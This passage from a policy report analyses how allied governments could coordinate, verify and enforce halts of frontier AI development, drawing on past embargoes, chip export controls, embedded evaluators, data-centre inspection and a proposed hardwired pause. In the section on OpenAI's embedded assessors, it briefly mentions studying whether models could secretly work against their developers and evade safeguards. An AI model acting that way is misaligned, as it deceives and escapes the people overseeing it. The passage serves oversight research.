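|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3 | 3.1 | −12.2 |
| All others | 5.3 | 11.5 | +6.2 |
| Total | 20.6 | 14.6 | −6.0 |

Other suppliers replaced about half of the missing American grain within six months. The Soviet Union had to buy from many small sellers, pay somewhat higher prices and cope with congestion where the grain arrived.

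The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* gives a higher figure, reporting that the Soviet Union replaced about 15 of the 17 million tons, partly by exporting less to its own allies, who could still buy Western grain. But it argues that this total understates the embargo's effect, because the replacement grain was mostly wheat. Cochrane's figures suggest that some 12 million tons of the blocked grain were corn, which the Soviet Union wanted for its livestock. Soviet meat production from January to August 1980 was 4 per cent lower than a year earlier, though the poor 1979 harvest must explain some of that.

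The grain trade could also shift without anyone openly breaking a promise. American corn exports rose by nearly 6 per cent in the first eight months of 1980, because the United States found new buyers while other countries sold more to the Soviet Union. According to GAO's *Suspension of Grain Sales to Soviet Union* (1981), the embargo was hard to monitor and the Soviet Union made up much of the shortfall.

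Allied restraint did not last long. By 1 July, about 24 weeks after the Washington meeting, Canada, Australia and the European Community had made new sales to the Soviet Union for the coming year. Argentina had signed a five-year agreement to supply corn, sorghum and soybeans. Cochrane expected the embargo to weaken further as competitors lost interest, grain reached the Soviet Union through third countries and other producers expanded. President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981.

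The embargo may have hurt American grain exports long after it ended. Four agricultural economists found that corn and wheat exports never really regained their earlier volumes and that the American share of the world market fell over the next four decades, according to a summary by FERN, a food and farming news service. One partial embargo can hardly explain all of that decline, but buyers who have lost a supplier once have reason to look for another, as A's customers might after a halt.

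C's government would have an easier start than Canada's did. Canada gave up sales from the first day, whereas C would lose nothing from being held to A's level until week 20, when it reached that level. The government would need patience only after that.

### The gas pipeline sanctions of 1982

Reagan soon asked the allies for a different sacrifice, and they refused. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, he blamed the Soviet Union and stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that made equipment under American licences. The ban covered even contracts they had already signed.

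Britain used a law protecting trading interests to forbid British companies to comply with the sanctions. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver compressors for the pipeline. The Italian and West German governments also backed their companies' contracts. Washington responded by denying American goods and technology to companies that had shipped equipment, but Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November, about five months after extending them.

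The European companies had orders for roughly 120 large turbines based on designs by the American company General Electric. Some of the American parts had already arrived, and a French company had a licence to make more. The sanctions caused delays and extra costs, but the European companies kept supplying the project, and Siberian gas was reaching France by early 1984. The Soviet Union also bought pipe-laying machines from the Japanese company Komatsu instead of from its American competitor Caterpillar.

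European governments had strong reasons to refuse. Unemployment was high, their companies had binding contracts, and their countries wanted the gas. They also resented the American claim to control companies on European soil. And Reagan had let American farmers resume grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before, so he was asking Europeans to give up Soviet business after restoring it for Americans.

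A request to C that left B free would meet the same objection. Using American parts or licences to restrict C before asking its government would be received even worse.

### Chipmaking tools from 2023

American officials had more success with chipmaking equipment, though it took most of a year. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. American toolmakers complained that foreign competitors could keep selling there. American officials then asked Japan, home of Tokyo Electron, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, to adopt similar controls.

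Japan and the Netherlands agreed in outline in January 2023 and wrote the controls into their own laws. Japan's controls, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect on 23 July, 41 weeks after the American rules. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September, after 47 weeks. In the hypothetical case, Developer C and Developer D, which is in China, would both have overtaken Developer A long before 41 weeks had passed.

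It is hard to say how much of the lost American business Dutch and Japanese companies took over in the meantime. China's share of ASML's sales of new machines and other systems rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, but this may not have been backfilling. No American company makes comparable lithography machines, ASML was working through old orders for equipment that was still legal, and Chinese buyers were stocking up before the controls began. Tokyo Electron competes more directly with American companies, but those companies were also still selling China plenty of older equipment.

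Japan and the Netherlands had their own worries about Chinese military technology, their companies depended on American parts and customers, and the United States had already restrained its own companies. The three countries negotiated as a small group. Casey says the United States increasingly prefers small groups because larger ones find it so hard to agree. A group that prepared its laws before a halt could save most of those 41 to 47 weeks.

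### The request about Micron

The closest precedent for asking an allied government to keep its AI lab from filling the gap involves memory chips. In March 2023 China's internet regulator began a security review of Micron, an American chipmaker. Press reports in April said that the White House had asked South Korea to urge Samsung and SK Hynix, Micron's two largest competitors, not to fill the gap if China banned Micron's products. In May the regulator told Chinese operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron.

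South Korean officials said publicly that the companies would make their own decisions. Later reports suggested that the government would not encourage them to take Micron's customers, which is much weaker than forbidding it. Both companies had reason to be careful because they needed American permission to equip their factories in China. They also had reason to sell, because China was a major customer and memory prices had collapsed.

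Micron said in June 2023 that about half of its revenue from customers based in China, a low double-digit percentage of its total revenue, was at risk. No public figures show how much of that business went to the South Korean companies, to Chinese ones or to nobody. Nobody could say whether the South Korean companies had honoured the request, because it was made quietly and didn't require them to report.

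### A draft rule for AI halts

A comparable rule for AI should copy the consultation step from the no-undercut rules and add the deadlines and reports that they lack. In plain words, its members could agree to the following:

1. When a developer halts because its model is dangerous, its government notifies the other members within two days. The notice states which activity has stopped, at what capability level, on what evidence, and when the government will review the halt.
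2. From the same day, the halting government keeps its other developers from passing that level.
3. Every member requires its own developers to give 30 days' warning before they expect to pass the level.
4. A member that receives such a warning consults the halting government. Its developer stays at or below the level for those 30 days, and for up to 30 more if evaluators need the time.
5. The member then makes its own decision. If it lets the developer go ahead, it first gives every member its reasons in writing.
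6. The notice lapses when the halt ends. It also lapses after 26 weeks unless the halting government renews it with fresh evidence, or immediately if that government lets one of its own developers pass the level.
7. If a member holds its developer back after the consultation, the halting country pays an agreed share of the cost.

The two days match the Nuclear Suppliers Group's average in 2002, and the two 30-day periods add up to 60 days, Wassenaar's longest deadline. The written reasons would let members see who had undercut whom, something GAO couldn't work out. The domestic restraint in step 2 answers the complaint Europeans made in 1982. Because the notice itself sets the level, the rule would also cover a danger that nobody had listed before.

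For a release halt, members would apply the same steps only to releases. They would also have to decide whether voluntary halts count. Voluntary halts probably should count, but only if an independent evaluator has confirmed the danger, which is the same condition that applies at home.

### What the rule would gain in the hypothetical case

Suppose A halts training for 30 weeks and B stays at or below A's level. C would reach that level at week 20, so it would have to give warning at about week 16. The table shows where C would be when A restarted.

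| What C's government does | C's position at week 30 |
|---|---|
| Has no rule | 10 weeks ahead of A |
| Consults for 30 days and approves | 10 weeks ahead of A |
| Consults for 60 days and approves | 5.7 weeks ahead of A |
| Keeps C at A's level until the halt ends | Level with A |

A 30-day consultation doesn't delay C, because it ends just as C reaches the level. The longer consultation delays C by 4.3 weeks. Consultation alone therefore can't preserve A's lead, and the rule is useful mainly if it leads C's government to refuse.

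It might. The government would have time for its own evaluators to examine the danger, and it would have to explain any approval to its allies in writing. It could also promise in advance to refuse if evaluators from both countries found the same danger in C's next model. That promise would be stronger than any existing no-undercut rule but would still leave the final decision to the government.

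A veto like CoCom's would protect A even better, since A's government could block C by itself. But that government could also use the veto to hold C back for commercial reasons, and C's government knows which country used CoCom's veto most. Allies might accept a veto for one or two catastrophic dangers, such as a model that helps make biological weapons, but they are unlikely to accept one for capability in general.

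The 30-day warning is the weakest part of the draft because C could pass the level without expecting to. Members would have to require the warning before any training run that could plausibly reach that level, and then test the model during training. C would face more false alarms as a result.

### Paying for restraint

In 1980 the United States compensated its own grain industry but not its allies. The government took over contracts worth $2.5 billion that grain exporters could no longer fulfil, according to GAO, and also bought grain from farmers. GAO reported that the government had never before tried to offset the effects of such a suspension on American agriculture. Cochrane put total spending at $2.5 billion to $3 billion but expected the final cost to be $1.5 billion or less, since farmers would repay loans and the government could resell the grain. Canada and Australia received nothing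 comparable for limiting their own grain sales, and soon stopped limiting them.

The Agriculture Department's pricing of those contracts is a useful model. The department paid exporters what they would have received from the Soviet sales, minus their profits and any premium they were due because the buyer was Soviet, so exporters avoided a loss without gaining from the embargo.

For C, the equivalent would be the cost of the chips and staff it couldn't use, minus what it earned from using them for something else. Suppose C spends $50 million a week on computing for its next model, and its government holds it at A's level from week 20 to week 30. If C can use 60 per cent of that capacity to serve customers at a price that covers its costs, it loses the other 40 per cent of $500 million, or $200 million. C would have to show that it had reached A's level. Otherwise it could claim payment for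 a model it was never going to finish.

This formula would not pay C for the chance to become the world's leading developer. C's shareholders may value that chance at many billions, and no government is likely to pay them for it. Compensation can reassure a government that already thinks the danger is real, because the government can tell voters that the country isn't bearing the cost alone, but it won't persuade a government that mainly wants to get ahead.

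The halting country could also offer benefits other than money. It could guarantee access to American models under a contract that provides for damages if Washington withdraws that access. Early access to A's finished safety research would help C more directly.

It is hard to decide who should pay. A levy on all the halting country's developers seems fairer than charging A alone, which would discourage A from stopping. But B would certainly object to paying the levy while its own progress was restricted.

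The United States has used threats as well as payments. The Battle Act of 1951 made military, economic and financial aid conditional on joining the embargo on the Soviet bloc. The threat was persuasive when western Europe needed American aid to rebuild. An ally today is more likely to treat a similar threat as a reason to build its own models.

### Where the comparison with exports fails

Holding C back would require more of its government than no-undercut rules have ever required of a member. Under those rules, an exporter refuses to sell to somebody else, so when Y turns down a suspicious laboratory, it loses one sale and its company keeps the technology. C would have to refrain from making something for itself, and its government would give up progress in an industry that it may consider vital to the country's independence.

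Most governments also have no licence to refuse, because a developer can start a training run without one. A company does need a licence to export a listed item, so an official sees the application before the goods leave. C's government would need a new law to keep even a sincere promise. Without that law it could only make a request, as South Korea reportedly did.

A halt also doesn't involve a particular buyer. Australia Group members can compare two fermenters going to the same laboratory, but governments would have to compare two models that may have different strengths. If A stopped because its model was too good at hacking, C could argue that its own model was weaker at hacking, even if it was better at everything else. Members would need a common test for each danger, and C's engineers would soon learn what the test measured and could adjust their model to pass it.

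Partial compliance is also worth less with AI than it was in the grain embargo. Argentina's refusal weakened the embargo, but each country that held back still added to the Soviet shortage, which was about 6 million tons in the first half of 1980 even after others had replaced half of the American grain. With AI, a single developer that passes the dangerous level can create the whole danger, however many others have stopped, so one capable developer's refusal could defeat the safety purpose of a halt.

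A notice about a halt also reveals more than a notice about a fermenter, because other governments, and perhaps their companies, learn from it how far A had got. That can encourage a close rival to speed up. C's government should therefore receive the level and the evidence in confidence, through its evaluators, and tell C only whether it may continue.

One difference makes restraint easier in C's case. Y's refusal to sell the fermenter mostly protects the laboratory's possible victims, who may live far from Y. But if C built a dangerous model, C's own country would be among the first places exposed to it. If that country's government believes the evidence, it has a reason to stop C that doesn't depend on loyalty to A.

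## Checking compliance and restricting access to chips

A government that keeps Developer A idle for weeks needs to know whether B and C are holding back, which requires better evidence than the Micron request produced. It also needs something to withhold from them if they aren't.

If a company breaks a halt on releasing models, the public soon finds out, but checking a halt on training or internal use requires access to the company, its chips or its staff. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between restrictions on training, post-training (later stages such as reinforcement learning) and inference (running a finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, officials have to monitor inference, and checks on training runs matter less.

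### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. No other evaluator has this much access. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

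METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under an earlier, separate arrangement that gave Anthropic wider rights to redact. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Redaction would do less harm in a halt, because A's government mainly needs to know whether B has stopped, and an evaluator can confirm that without describing B's methods.

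Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The last column of the table covers how much their current work would help a government check a training halt.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Use in checking a training halt |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Little, because it studies how models behave |
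| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some, for the runs it monitors |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Some, for that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Little |

On these terms, none of the four would be responsible for finding out whether OpenAI was also training something else. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

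OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors can learn. It often approves each member of the team and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

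Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. That right could be valuable during a halt, because a refusal to confirm that a training run had stopped would itself be a warning.

Even full access has limits. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. Checking whether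 a few large training runs have stopped is a much smaller job than auditing a whole company, but evaluators at B's offices may miss work B does through a subsidiary or on computers it rents elsewhere.

Arranging access for evaluators also takes time. METR got access to Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's proposal, and OpenAI's more limited programme began 65 days after Altman's pledge. B catches up with A after 56 days. If B started negotiating with evaluators only when A stopped, and took as long as OpenAI did, it would overtake A before they arrived.

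### Reports of large training runs

A government could require developers to report the size, location and purpose of every large training run before it starts. The weakness is that developers would write these reports themselves.

Officials can partly check compliance with arithmetic. The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. A developer with 100,000 such chips needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A developer with 10,000 needs about 41 weeks, so it couldn't finish such a run during a 12-week halt. Officials who know how many chips B has can therefore work out which violations are possible.

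Like limits on training runs, these reports don't cover smaller runs or better algorithms. They also don't show whether B is using a finished model to speed up its research, unless the law requires them to include that too.

President Biden ordered companies in 2023 to report plans for training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's two-week notification rule is in force. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require reports on models and on the risks of using them internally, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. He warns that enforcement would depend on one new Commerce Department official. The states would permanently lose their own powers in this area, so nobody else could act if that official chose not to.

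### Records of who has the chips

The calculation requires an accurate count of chips. Most of B's chips would be in a few very large data centres. Advanced chips are also expensive, and companies record buying them, selling them and claiming tax deductions for them. Governments could combine these records into a register, but it would have to list renters as well as owners, because developers rent so much of their compute.

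Sales records alone can fail to show where chips end up. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use 5G phone networks to authorise chips, points out that export controls govern sales without verifying where the chips go. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In an earlier case, prosecutors alleged that illegal exports had continued for almost three years. Investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records long after the chips had left, by which time a 12-week halt would have ended.

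*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the United States could introduce in about a year. Some verify where chips are, others that buyers and cloud customers are legitimate, and others what customers use the chips for. The Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can confirm that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

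For B and C, both governments probably know where the main data centres are, so they mainly need to find out what happens inside them.

### Inspecting data centres

An inspector can count the chips, check how they are connected, and examine the records of which jobs ran on them. But training and inference often use the same hardware. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia makes, remain the default for training and for flexible kinds of inference. A data center full of GPUs could therefore be serving customers or training the next model.

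Power use may help tell them apart, because different workloads make a chip draw electricity in different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200 chip. Its data set has 930 five-second recordings of undisguised training, inference and other work, and 680 adversarial ones that test whether a disguised workload can fool the method. This is a sensible start, but a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips. A government would want to see the method work at that scale before relying on it.

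Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because a model spends much of this stage producing answers, which is inference. Inspectors who found mostly inference might still be looking at a training run.

AI Futures Project proposes a temporary pause during which all compute either serves outside customers or sits idle. This would make the inspectors' job easier, because they could compare the work the chips did with the requests customers sent and paid for, and ask B to explain any large difference.

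AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting inspectors throughout the company. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The proposal is for inspectors from the United States and China, but allies could use the same method with less fear of espionage. The method relies on monitoring systems that companies already run, so it could begin sooner than one that requires new chips or other devices. It would also expose B's secrets to outsiders, so B would want strict rules on who the inspectors were and where they could work next.

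A 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends several independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people. Many of the technical layers still need building or testing.

### Employees who report a breach

Training a frontier model takes a large team, whose members will know if training continues during a halt. Suppose 50 employees know about a secret run, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. With 200 employees, it rises to about 98 per cent. But colleagues influence each other, so a loyal or frightened team might stay silent. A company could also keep the group small or tell its staff that the work was permitted.

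Employees can reveal intentions, which a chip register doesn't record. They can also report small but important violations, such as using a new model for forbidden research. But an employee may misunderstand a project or hold a grudge, so a report should lead to an inspection before any penalty.

California's frontier safety law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to pass whistleblower protections too. A law for halts should cover voluntary ones, because if B has only promised to stop, breaking the promise may not be illegal, and an employee who reports it could fall outside protections that apply to violations of law. The law should also override confidentiality agreements and let employees go directly to the agency or an embedded evaluator. Under Apollo's terms, at least, OpenAI's assessors have to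 involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. That requirement would discourage the people a halting government most needs to hear from.

### Who controls the supply of chips

If these checks reveal a violation by B, the halting government can use fines and court orders. It has no such authority over C, so if C's government won't act, the governments that control the chip supply could restrict C's chip purchases.

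Few industries are as concentrated as chipmaking, where a handful of firms dominate several stages of production. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The times in the table are rough estimates because they depend on stocks and contracts.

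| What suppliers could withhold | Main suppliers | When C would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Large cloud companies, mostly American | At once |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD in the United States | At the next delivery |
| Fabrication (making the chips) | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States well behind | In weeks or months, when stocks run out |
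| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | In weeks or months |
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, using mirrors from Zeiss in Germany | In years |

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and Zeiss is its only source of mirrors for them. If either refused to sell, that would stop new factories but not the machines already in use. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would affect those machines sooner, but it would also reduce the supply of chips to everyone else.

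A second lab that designed its own chips would still depend on this supply chain. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own chips but rely on other companies to fabricate them and supply memory.

The table also shows how many governments would have to agree. The United States could cut off cloud services and finished chips by itself, but it would need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany for the rest, and C might be based in one of those countries. The United States took most of a year to align Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools against China, and allies would be slower to act against one of their own.

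### How soon a cut-off would hurt

A developer that owns its chips can keep using them after its suppliers stop delivering. Suppose C planned to double its stock of chips every year, and its rate of progress is proportional to the fraction of the planned stock it has. After 12 weeks without deliveries, it would have 15 per cent fewer chips than planned. But the shortage would have grown gradually, so C would have lost less than one week of progress. After a year without deliveries, it would have half the planned number and would have lost about 14 weeks of progress.

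Rented chips give governments much faster leverage. If C rents half its compute from American cloud companies and loses it on the first day of a 12-week halt, it will run at half speed and lose 6 weeks of progress.

| What C loses | Progress lost in 12 weeks | Progress lost in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All new deliveries | 0.9 weeks | 14.5 weeks |
| Half its current compute, which it rents | 6 weeks | 26 weeks |

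Neither measure stops C completely, and C could move its remaining chips from serving customers to training. That might protect its next model but harm the hospitals and companies that use the current one. After a cut-off, other developers would also learn to own their chips and keep a reserve, so the threat would probably work better the first time.

Suppliers would be wise to start with the mildest step. They could refuse new rentals first, then new deliveries, and end existing rentals only if an inspection had confirmed a serious violation. C's government should know in advance what would restore the supply. A sudden cut-off would provoke a quarrel like the one over the pipeline sanctions of 1982.

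### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed in a working paper that the chip supply be used to stop frontier training worldwide for about ten years. Their plan does not suit a 12-week halt at one company, but it is the most ambitious account of what control over chips could achieve. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in an article published in English by Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

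The plan would change which chips the world produces:

1. Governments register nearly all existing chips that can train frontier models.
2. Manufacturers stop making such chips.
3. They make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones.
4. Until enough of the new chips are available, inspectors verify that the old ones aren't training frontier models.
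5. Owners gradually retire the old chips.

Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict operations that training a model requires but running one does not. Designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards. Customers would keep the benefits of existing AI, and researchers could still use some training-capable chips for declared and open work in internationally governed "scientific preserves."

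The plan relies on frontier training being too big to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that training a small model on a single computer may be undetectable. But they calculate that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheat would have to disguise what the chips were being used for throughout. They also assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can verify the other's compliance.

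Their estimate of a decade or more depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous successor to Astra would need a million of today's chips for five months. The table shows how many chips a five-month run would need later.

| Time in which the compute needed halves | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | About 420,000 chips | About 177,000 |
| 2 years | About 177,000 | About 31,000 |
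| 1 year | About 31,000 | About 1,000 |

If efficiency improves slowly, anyone violating the pause would still need an enormous data centre after ten years, but if it improves quickly, a thousand hidden chips would be enough by then, and the pause would probably fail much sooner. A pause might slow this progress because researchers could test fewer ideas at full scale. Progress would still continue, since they could experiment with small models and get help from approved ones.

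*Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing a paper on verification methods, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small for governments to police. *AI breakout time* adds a reason to pause early. Existing models help build their successors, so progress may be fastest just before developers reach a dangerous capability. A pause that begins at Astra's level leaves a violator with less progress to make, and better tools, than an earlier pause would have.

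### Replacing the world's chips

Replacing the world's chips with inference-only ones would be slow. If companies needed two years to design the new chips and start mass production, and could then replace a quarter of the old stock each year, the process would take six years. During that time, governments would depend on inspecting chips that can still train models. Fithian acknowledges that the inspection tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

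Some inference-only hardware already exists. The start-up Taalas makes a chip, the HC1, with the weights of one model built permanently into the silicon, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas says the chip produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though independent tests had not confirmed this when the article appeared. The HC1 holds Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips.

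The HC1 also shows why training is hard to separate from use. It has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the built-in model behaves. Customers want adapters because without them a model fixed in silicon can't improve, and a newly discovered flaw might require replacing every chip. But making an adapter is a form of training, so regulators would have to decide how large adapters could be before they counted as a new model.

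Inference can be dangerous too. If Astra or a similar model could already carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, chips that ran it more cheaply would increase the danger unless the approval process had excluded that model. Companies whose models were approved would also gain a privileged position, and Eichengreen and colleagues warn that they could become monopolists unless governments regulate them.

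Opponents doubt that the agreement would last. Eichengreen and colleagues are encouraged by efforts to contain nuclear weapons. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states. It credits American protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. The hardwired pause would rely on physical limits on supply as well as promises, which is an advantage only while the supply bottlenecks last, and they may not. China had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), though Fithian thinks China is still far from making every part of the supply chain itself.

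### What could be ready within weeks

For a halt lasting weeks, people are more useful than new hardware. Evaluators already working inside B could report on the first day whether its large runs had stopped. Protected employees could report a breach at any time, and inspectors could begin with the data centres officials already know about. Governments could also demand training-run reports within days if a law allowed it, and American cloud companies could cut off a customer almost as quickly. All of this depends on contracts and laws that governments must put in place before A stops.

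Location checks and better controls on cloud customers would take longer, about a year by Avellar and Grunewald's estimate. Methods that use power measurements to tell training from inference need testing in real data centres, and inference-only chips would take years. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that the form of pacing they prefer will be impossible unless the government prepares now. They recommend faster work on verification technology and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, roughly eight times its present budget.

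The early methods don't have to be perfect if a government combines them. Suppose evaluators would miss a secret training run 30 per cent of the time, employees would fail to report it 40 per cent of the time, and data-centre inspectors would miss it half the time. If these failures are independent, all three methods would miss the run only 6 per cent of the time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a 94 per cent chance of detection would reduce the necessary penalty from 2 points to about 1.07. But a company that deceived its evaluators might deceive the inspectors in the same way, so the real chance of detection would be lower, and the penalty should leave a wide margin.

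## Allowing for China and other governments outside the agreement

The halting government can fine B, and C's government can inspect C's data centres, but no allied government can fine or inspect Developer D in China. Opponents of an allied halt therefore argue that every week of restraint helps China, which has not agreed to any. The four-developer case gives an idea of how much it would help.

### What holding B and C back would cost

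Before the halt, A has the best model outside China and is 39 weeks ahead of D. The table shows the lead the best of A, B and C would have over D afterwards, if D keeps its normal speed.

| Length of the halt | Only A halts | A and B halt | A, B and C halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 31 weeks ahead | 27 weeks ahead | 27 weeks ahead |
| 26 weeks | 31 weeks ahead | 19 weeks ahead | 13 weeks ahead |
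| 39 weeks | 31 weeks ahead | 19 weeks ahead | Level |
| 52 weeks | 31 weeks ahead | 19 weeks ahead | 13 weeks behind |

In a 12-week halt, holding B and C back shortens the lead over China by a further 4 weeks. Restraining B accounts for all 4, because C would still be behind A when the halt ended. The objection is therefore weak for a short halt. It is much stronger for a half-year halt, in which restraining B and C shortens the lead by 18 weeks. After 39 weeks, D has caught up.

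D may not keep its normal speed, however. AI Futures Project estimates that the raw American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because it would have less to copy. Making four to eight months of progress in a year is one-third to two-thirds of normal speed. D could also speed up, for instance if its government responded to the halt by giving it more money and chips. The next table assumes that A, B and C all halt.

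| D's speed | After 12 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks | D catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of normal | 33 weeks behind | 26 weeks behind | 13 weeks behind | Week 78 |
| Normal | 27 weeks behind | 13 weeks behind | 13 weeks ahead | Week 39 |
| One and a half times normal | 21 weeks behind | Level | 39 weeks ahead | Week 26 |

If only A halts, D can keep learning from B's new models, and after 12 weeks it is 31 weeks behind the alliance. If all three halt and D falls to half speed, the gap is 33 weeks, so restraining B and C gives the alliance a bigger lead. The two policies produce the same lead when D runs at two-thirds of normal speed, since 39 − 12 × 2/3 = 31. AI Futures Project's range is at or below two-thirds.

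A 12-week halt may be too short to slow D that much. Chinese developers could keep distilling the models already on sale and working through methods already published. If D kept its normal speed for 8 weeks and then fell to half speed, it would make 10 weeks of progress and end 29 weeks behind. Restraining B and C would then shorten the lead over D by 2 weeks. Published estimates of China's position differ by months, so nobody could reliably measure a loss that small.

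The alliance can also end the halt. AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Suppose D starts 39 weeks behind, and the allies want to stay at least 13 weeks ahead and need 4 weeks to restart training. At normal speed, D cuts the lead to 13 weeks in week 26, so the allies must decide to restart by week 22. If D works one and a half times as fast, or starts only 30 weeks behind, they must decide by about week 13. A long halt therefore requires regular, independent estimates of D's position.

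### Theft, copying and downloadable models

If Chinese spies stole the weights of A's best model, D would have an equally good one overnight, whether or not A had halted. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if the United States raced to build superhuman AI, China could have it almost as soon. Slowing down while rapidly improving security might even leave the United States further ahead when it matters most.

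Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of theft if only A halts, and theft would wipe out the whole lead. The expected lead is then 70 per cent of 31 weeks, or about 22 weeks. If A, B and C all halt and use the time to cut the chance of theft to 15 per cent, the expected lead is 85 per cent of 27 weeks, or about 23 weeks. These probabilities are invented, but one of Anthropic's main reasons for delaying its own training was to protect its weights better.

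How much D can copy depends on the kind of halt. Under a training halt, A's existing models stay on sale, and D can keep distilling them until it approaches their level. Under a release halt, A keeps training but doesn't release its new models, so D can't copy them. A, B and C could then increase their lead in unreleased models, though their customers would have to wait for better models and some might turn to Chinese ones.

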